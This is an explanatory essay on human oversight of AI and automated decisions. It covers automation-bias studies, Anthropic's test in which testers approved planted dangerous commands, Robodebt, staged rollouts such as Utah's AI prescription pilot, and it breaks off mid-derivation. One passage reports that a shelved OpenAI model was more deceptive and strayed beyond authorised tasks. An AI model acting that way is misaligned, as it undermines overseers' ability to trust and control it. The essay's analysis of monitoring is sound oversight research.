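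Doctors can be misled by faulty AI advice even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to consult suggestions from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given sound advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the bad advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

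Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

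AI advice can still be useful despite these results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided. An office could therefore be better off overall with an agent whose errors its staff rarely catch, but it shouldn't count on the staff for much protection against those errors.

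The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

Recruiters can adopt the bias of an AI that advises them. University of Washington researchers had people choose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose equally across groups without AI, but *BiasLab* (2026) reports that they picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when the recommendations were biased.

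People do not always defer to machines. In the largest experiment on professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants in 2023. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The professionals often ignored both AIs. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

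Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women, but with the generic AI their choices tended to go against women. So although participants kept a good deal of independence, their modest deference to the AI was enough to change who suffered discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

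There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and the specialists' notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors without the chatbot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public in an experiment and found a rate of automation bias below 10% in both groups.

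Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the bias by using people who don't care about the outcome. But they may also understate it, because frequent errors give overseers good reason to stay alert. The machine was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Vigilance tends to fall when errors are rare, such as one in every hundred cases.

### Approving an agent's every step

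Software developers have more experience of approving an agent's actions than almost anyone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests were probably harmless. (Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a domestic violence risk assessment system, in 95% of cases, and that figure is ambiguous for the same reason.) But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off, which makes inattention more likely.

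Anthropic also ran a direct test on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

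Human review would also have added little to the automated check. The testers caught only six commands that the check had missed, so adding a typical human approver would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more work done. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the result, though. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

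In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems. The experiment supports this division of work fairly well. It gives little reason to ask a person about every command, but it didn't test a person who sees one important request a day.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something bigger. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. Many of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but the users were at least reading the plans. The county might do better to have a caseworker approve the agent's plan for a batch of claims, including which documents it will demand and from whom, rather than 400 letters.

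### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when human review is mostly nominal. Between 2016 and 2019, the government used an automated system to find and recover overpaid benefits. The system compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, with their tax records, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice.

Tax records covered a whole year, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme often spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income, and she would appear to owe money.

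Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. In theory the staff had the power and the understanding to overrule the system, but they lacked a reason to do so.

Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. From 2017, members of the national appeals tribunal set aside some debts that were based on averaging, but the government kept averaging other people's incomes. It conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced refunds for about 470,000 debts. An appeal can correct a single case without fixing the cause, unless someone is responsible for checking whether the same mistake affected others.

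Better-motivated staff would not necessarily have caught the problem. A reviewer who checked that the system had divided A$26,000 by 26 correctly would have approved the notice. She would have had to compare the result with payslips or question the rule itself to see the error. An audit of a few hundred notices against real payslips would probably have exposed the error within weeks.

### Green's case against oversight rules

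Robodebt's reviewers gave the scheme an appearance of control. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that oversight rules generally do the same. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defined it precisely.

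Green argues that governments accept algorithms in high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person can correct them, but the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green concludes that the condition reassures the public without protecting it, and that agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court warned about errors and bias in such scores and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

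He adds that oversight shifts the blame to the human operator, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. The operator similarly protects the people who designed or bought an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it.

After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who called it "sloppy" investigative work. The officers did make a bad mistake, but other people had decided to give them a system that the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

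Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to show that it works before they rely on it. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It would then test people working with the algorithm, first laypeople and then the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and monitoring would continue afterward. For decisions that need little discretion, he would let a trustworthy algorithm work mostly alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

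The premise that people can't oversee algorithms reliably is a little too strong. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and the evidence on experts doing familiar work also counts against it. He shows that courts and agencies cite oversight to justify algorithms, but not that they would have rejected those algorithms without it. If an agency was going to buy the system anyway, an overseer who catches a third of the errors is better than none.

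His proposal withstands both objections because it doesn't depend on oversight usually failing. If the county's caseworkers are good at catching errors, a test will show it. The test described earlier, which hides 50 wrong refusals among 1,000 recommendations, would take a few weeks at most. Public approval could take much longer, and the delay would hurt families in the backlog.

### The arithmetic of review

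Suppose a large agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each decision, the reviews take 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 60% of the errors a reviewer sees, which is far better than Anthropic's testers managed.

| What people review | Shifts a day | Errors caught | Errors left |
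|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 42 | 60 | 40 |
| Every decision, twice, by independent reviewers | 83 | 84 | 16 |
| A random 10% | 4 | 6 | 94 |
| The most doubtful 10%, if it contains 70 of the errors | 4 | 42 | 58 |

Reviewers can also create errors. If they wrongly overturn just 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add 99 mistakes while removing 60. Review reduces errors here only if people wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.6% of correct decisions. This is a real danger, since Green cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Wrongly overturned decisions matter less if they are less serious than the mistakes that review removes, as when a caseworker wrongly turns a refusal into a payment.

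A random sample catches few errors but can show that the error rate has changed. If the agent's error rate doubles, reviewers of the 10% sample will find about 12 errors a day instead of six. On a single day, that difference could be chance. Over a working week, they would find about 60 instead of 30, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The sample will still understate the error rate, because the reviewers miss 40% of the errors in it. If the true rate is 1%, they would report 0.6%. The agency can correct for this if it knows what share of errors its reviewers miss, and planting errors is a good way to find out.

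### Remedies

Airports have long used software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. EDPS recommends planting errors in the same way for overseers of automated systems because it keeps them alert and gives them feedback. It gives no figure for how much detection improves, so the case for using planted errors to measure detection is stronger than the case for using them to improve it. Showing trainees examples of a system's failures can also reduce automation bias, although Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

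A second reviewer, like a second agent, adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the first. If both reviewers in the table miss the same 40 errors, the agency pays for 83 shifts and catches 60 errors instead of 84. A reviewer who sees her colleague's signature may also trust it. EDPS therefore distinguishes between having a second person check the first one's decision and having two people decide at the same time without seeing each other's answers. The second arrangement protects better against shared bias, and the AI Act's requirement that two people "separately" verify a biometric match is close to it.

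Reviewing only doubtful cases saves the most labor, but it requires a way to identify them. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide if the agent is confidently wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used other models instead. In the study, 72 physicians received six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, with its color based on the average rating of three models from different families.

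The physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't show whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure caused the improvement. Physicians may also trust a green light too much when all three models make the same mistake. Still, this is some of the best evidence that telling people where to look improves their oversight.

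Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced people's over-reliance. But the caseworker then does the whole job herself, so the agent saves her no time. The county could ask for this on one claim in twenty, which would keep her skills up and show how often she and the agent disagree when she hasn't seen its answer.

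Explanations are less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. A link to the exact payslip line the county's agent used would probably help more than a fluent paragraph about why the claimant is ineligible.

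The county is also small enough to focus its caseworkers' time on the claims where mistakes do the most harm. Reviewing all 4,000 monthly claims for 20 minutes each would take about 167 shifts, or roughly eight full-time caseworkers. If the agent recommends refusing 600 of them, reviewing only those would take 25 shifts, little more than a month's work for one caseworker. The office could review more claims at first, as Utah did by having physicians check early renewals in its prescription pilot, and cut back once the audits justified it.

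## Staged rollout

Operators can widen an agent's use in stages by reviewing every decision at first and fewer later, or by adding offices, drugs, roads or customers one group at a time. Utah's prescription pilot does both, and the state has published enough about it to show where such a plan can go wrong.

### What a stage needs

Before each stage, someone has to decide whom the agent can affect, what to measure, who decides on the next stage and how to go back. In its first stage of 200 claims, the county would compare the agent's refusals with the caseworkers' separate decisions and count the days each family waits for payment. After three months, the county's auditor, who gains nothing from a wider rollout, would decide whether to continue. If she said no, the caseworkers would take the claims back.

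However, switching the agent off doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. If it wrongly refused 30 families in February, a shutdown in March would still leave them without help for February's rent. The county would also need a list of every claim the agent had decided, and money to correct the mistakes.

Staged rollouts are usually compared to drug trials. According to general figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 tests a drug on 20 to 100 people, mostly to find a safe dose, phase 2 on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 on 300 to 3,000, often against a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after approval. The comparison makes most software rollouts look more rigorous than they are. Pharmacies sell the same drug that passed phase 3, but a developer may change an agent every month, so good results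 from the first stage may describe a version that nobody uses any more. Large drug trials also usually assign patients at random, which shows what would have happened without the drug, while a pilot that simply lets in more users has no such comparison.

### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Doctronic's AI health assistant answers patients' questions and can connect them with a physician. In October 2025, the company signed an agreement with two Utah agencies, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing, that lets its AI renew prescriptions. The pilot is part of the state's regulatory sandbox and began in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program in the country in which an AI system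 may legally take part in renewal decisions.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed even though its title calls it a draft. The Division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals, and not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients kept their right to sue. The waiver ran for 12 months, and either the Office or Doctronic could end it at any time, for any reason. Utah can't waive federal law, which technically doesn't let AI programs handle prescriptions. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

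A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national dispensing record, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

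The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion was not strict, since the Office proposed in the same memo that patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone, or any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, should have laboratory results on file.

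### How many renewals physicians check

In the first phase, the signed agreement required a physician to review every renewal for the first 250 patients in total before it reached the pharmacy. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, also gives the limit as 250 patients in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* instead says physicians reviewed the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

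The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed this rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement. Under the old rule, if 2% of requests were for blood thinners, the first 250 patients would have included only about five people who took them, and the AI could then have renewed blood thinners by itself. Doctronic lists drugs in at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

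Under the agreement, physicians in the second phase review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the prescription has gone out. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a 10% sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third. If five of the 1,000 renewals were dangerous, physicians reviewing all 1,000 could catch all five, while a 10% sample would probably include at most one.

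The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a human, but it sets no passing scores for these benchmarks. On a literal reading, the AI moves to the second phase when the 251st patient arrives. But in April, state officials told the medical board that the AI must first demonstrate consistent safety, and the Office now says the move requires its approval.

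### The first five months

The state published early results in May. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 66 of the 72. For the other six or so, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the 72 cases, leaving about two that neither would have approved on the information available.

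The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the procedure Fierce Healthcare describes biases the 97% figure in the AI's favour. The second physician saw only the cases the first had doubted, so the second review could correct a mistaken objection but not a mistaken approval. Both physicians also judged the renewals by the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the AI didn't ask, the reviewers may not have known about it.

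Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, which no physician would meet, but it still measures opinions about prescriptions rather than patient outcomes.

Some three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought were unlikely to hurt ordinary users. These findings are limited evidence of how safe the AI would be acting alone, because a physician was still approving every renewal.

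Physicians also considered 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious, so about nine in every 100 patients went to a physician who saw no need for the referral. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. It probably should, but the 91% figure is for the cautious version. A version that also approves the doubtful cases might do worse on them, and physicians would have to review it again to find out.

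### The medical board's objection

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that a physician has to consider at each renewal whether the drug, its dose and its side effects are still acceptable. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

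Officials refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that Doctronic reported monthly, that the state could cancel at any time, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

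The reply was convincing about the first phase, at least if the reviewing physicians were paying attention, but much less convincing about what would follow. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians objected to letting an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time, as the second phase would allow.

The board was also right that the state should have consulted it earlier. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list, and in its memo of May 6 the Office accepted much of the criticism. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and having the AI ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, recent surgery and other drugs before each renewal. It has since removed flecainide and the sedative butalbital. Consulting the boards earlier might have kept flecainide off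 the list.

Critics had also asked for the AI to see each patient's full medical record, since a dispensing record doesn't show a failing kidney or a new pregnancy. The Office considered requiring either the full record or a free video appointment, but decided only to have Doctronic recommend one or the other. It argued that many ordinary renewals are also made without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give an emergency refill from what is on file. The Office also worried about access, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But those adults could have used the free appointment, so a requirement would have shut out only the people who refused it. The Office conceded that the full record matters most in long-term illness.

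The memo also dealt with who pays when something goes wrong. Doctronic's terms of service excluded liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the exclusion and not applying the cap to renewals in the pilot. Companies in the sandbox must now carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves.

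### New pilots before the first had finished

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. By then the Office had begun an independent review of Doctronic's data and set up a working group with the medical board. The review is more useful than another five months of the company's own figures, provided the outside physicians look at approvals as well as disagreements.

In October Utah approved three more health pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state also announced outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside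 evaluators*, 2026).

Unlike Doctronic's agreement, the later ones set numerical thresholds that the AI has to meet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set the highest thresholds for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs.

| Pilot | Reviewed before the prescription goes out | Reviewed afterwards | Later sampling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None in the original agreement |
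| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health, first prescriptions for acne | Every prescription, by two physicians | Weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, and no missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a rule that the AI must never break, such as not treating a pregnant patient. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have failed Legion's standard. This shows why a pass mark has to be set before the results are known, since somebody who has already seen 91% can find a reason why 90% is enough. It doesn't prove that Doctronic's AI is worse, because the pilots involve different drugs and may not count agreement in the same way.

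The new pilots for first treatments also have a much better rollback procedure. If there is a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, the AI immediately stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. For a patient who already has the pills, a short supply helps more, because it limits how long a bad decision can last. The Office wanted patients on blood thinners to start with a 30-day renewal for this reason.

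### Driverless cars in California

California has staged the rollout of self-driving cars for longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel, and deployment, meaning use by the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The agencies can limit a permit to certain hours, streets, speeds and weather. When Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, it could do so only at night and in part of the city.

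In August 2023 the Commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because it had concluded that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

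The DMV could return Cruise to an earlier stage because the company kept its permit to test with safety drivers. But the decision took 22 days, partly because the regulator was relying on Cruise's account of the accident. The DMV said Cruise at first showed it video only up to the first stop, without the dragging that followed. Cruise disputed this. Utah also relies on the company it oversees, Doctronic, for its monthly reports.

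The most recent suspension was narrower, covering only freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years on city streets. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week after the ban, its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

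The freeway ban is a good argument for expanding a rollout by setting as well as by number of cars. Because freeways had been a separate step, California could withdraw them without restricting the rest of the service. Waymo's overall crash record is strong by its own analysis, but an average over millions of miles can hide a failure to handle roadblocks.

### Staged access to AI models

AI companies also release models in stages, and they usually decide for themselves when to begin the next stage. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake text. It published four versions between February and November, each larger than the last, and watched for misuse between releases. The fear turned out to be largely premature for that model. But OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn a version once it was published, because anyone could download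 it and keep it.

Companies now more often host their models themselves and widen the list of customers. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 is one example. In November the company offered a later model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. A company that hosts its own model can cut off a customer the same day, but it can't take back what the customer has already learned or built.

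Starting with approved organisations makes sense when the main danger is misuse, because a security company can use the model to fix its software before criminals get a similar model. It is a weaker test for harm from ordinary use, because security engineers won't use the model the way a lonely teenager or an overworked caseworker would.

A company can also stop before the first stage. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The testing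 was clearly more than a formality, since it blocked a finished product at one of the richest AI companies. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the test and judged the result, and it could have released the model without breaking any agreement like Utah's.

### What studies of regulatory sandboxes measure

Most research on regulatory sandboxes concerns finance and mainly measures how well the companies did. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an early and much-copied sandbox in 2016. In its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), it reported that about 90% of the firms that had finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that firms that entered the sandbox later raised 15% more capital than firms that didn't.

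These findings are useful to an entrepreneur or a finance ministry, but they provide little evidence of whether customers were better off. A high launch rate could mean that the regulator chose good firms or that it rarely stopped bad ones. To tell the difference, researchers would need to follow the customers and compare them with similar people who used ordinary products. They would also need to ask whether the regulator changed any rule because of what it had learned, which is supposed to be the reason for waiving the rule.

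In January, Utah also promised to track whether patients got their drugs on time and kept taking them, along with safety, costs and satisfaction, and to publish the findings. In March, Mello objected that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own evaluation. The state has since taken steps toward both. But after three months the Office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most of the promised measurements to later phases.

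Putting safety first is sensible, but it means early decisions give more weight to the AI's risks than to its benefits. The Office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. If faster renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, a long first phase would mean avoidable deaths. If they prevented none, there would be little reason to accept any risk from the AI. State law requires the Office to report its findings and outcomes to a legislative committee before November 30 each year, according to the Utah Legislature. If the report gave only agreement rates, legislators couldn't tell whether faster renewals were preventing deaths.

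### Early users, slow harms and moving gates

People who try something first are rarely typical. The Utah Office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" in its pilot, and the direction of that bias is hard to guess. Patients who are happy to photograph a pill bottle and chat with an AI may be younger and healthier than most, or they may have no doctor and conditions that nobody has checked for years. Many come back for a second or third prescription almost at once, according to Doctronic's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, so 250 prescriptions can represent far fewer than 250 people.

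The county could avoid most of this problem by choosing its 200 claims at random, since every claimant has to apply to it. It could also randomize the order in which its offices get the agent, so that the offices still waiting could serve as a comparison. Utah can't assign patients to the service because they have to choose it themselves, but it can refuse to expand the pilot to groups that the first phase hardly included. Counting to 250 separately within each medication group does this for drugs, but not for age or income.

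Some harms are harder to catch because they appear only at scale. Mello points out that physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to see patients and check for other problems. Nobody will notice if a few hundred patients skip that visit, but if most patients in the state skip it for five years, physicians may find cancers and failing kidneys later than they used to. Measuring how often physicians and an AI agree would not show why.

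Small early stages can't reveal this kind of harm, but a staged plan can keep the later steps small enough to reverse. For instance, Utah could leave some counties out of the final phase for two years and compare how often patients there and elsewhere see a doctor. It could also require a doctor's visit after a set number of renewals, as the Doctronic agreement already does. This would keep part of the old system's benefit, whether or not anyone has measured it.

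A company that has built a product also has a financial reason to expand its use, and each stage creates customers and officials who would be embarrassed to go back. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which people agree to one use of AI and soon find they have allowed many more, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that plans like Utah's start with full review by physicians and then make it occasional.

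Utah's record on this is mixed. The state has tightened the requirements for Doctronic, increasing the number of prescriptions to review and cutting the list by two drugs. But the overall program has grown quickly. In April, officials reassured the medical board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. By October, they had approved another company's AI to do so for acne and had asked the board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals. The time limit has also loosened. Doctronic's agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months, but the Office now says it may grant two.

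Acne cream is a relatively low-risk place to begin, and Nolla Health's safeguards are stricter than Doctronic's were. But Utah approved first prescriptions before the renewal pilot had reported on any patient whose prescription was renewed without advance review, so the second step did not depend on the result of the first. Utah stages the rollout within each pilot, but the order of the pilots has so far depended mostly on when companies applied.

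## Deciding when enough is known to lift a limit

To lift the limit, the county required its agent to wrongly refuse no more claimants than caseworkers do over twelve months. The county still has to decide how many claims to audit and whether the results count after the vendor changes the model. Some harms also don't show up in individual claims, so auditors would miss them however many claims they read.

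### Three meanings of "understood"

Understanding a harm can mean knowing how often it happens, why it happens or how to repair it. Any one of these can be enough to justify lifting a limit.

When an agent replaces a process with a known failure rate, knowing how often the agent fails is enough to lift the limit. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of eligible claimants and a sound audit shows that the agent wrongly refuses 1%, a county can let the agent decide refusals even if nobody can explain its mistakes.

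Regulators sometimes have to rely on knowing what caused a failure instead. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 Max after two crashes. It couldn't wait for a better safety record, because a grounded plane doesn't build one up. It let the plane fly again 20 months later, mainly because investigators had traced both crashes largely to flight-control software that relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had rewritten the software. But finding one fault doesn't rule out others. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight because of an unrelated manufacturing error.

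Correcting mistakes afterwards is enough when the harm is small and the office can fully undo it. If the county recalculates every payment at the end of the month and sends claimants whatever they are still owed, it doesn't much matter whether the agent underpaid 1% of them or 4%. But a wrongful refusal can lead to a family's eviction, and paying them later doesn't give them their home back. The county could therefore reasonably lift its limit on payments long before its limit on refusals.

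### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians ask which p would produce that much luck only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

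p ≈ 3 ÷ n

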